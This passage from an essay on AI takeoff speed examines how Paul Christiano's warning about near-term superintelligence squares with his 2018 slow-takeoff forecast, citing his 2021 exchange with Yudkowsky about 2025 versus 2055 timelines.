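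Christiano's warning doesn't mean he has accepted the arguments for a jump. When superintelligence arrives and how dangerous it is are separate questions from whether progress jumps, and in 2018 he already expected runaway growth. But the warning is hard to reconcile with the order of events he predicted then. If superintelligence comes within a year, the takeoff could count as slow by his test only if the economy took several years to respond. In 2021, Yudkowsky asked him whether his forecast would change if everything happened in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that some of the forecast's important assumptions would then have failed, and that he wouldn't put much stock in it.
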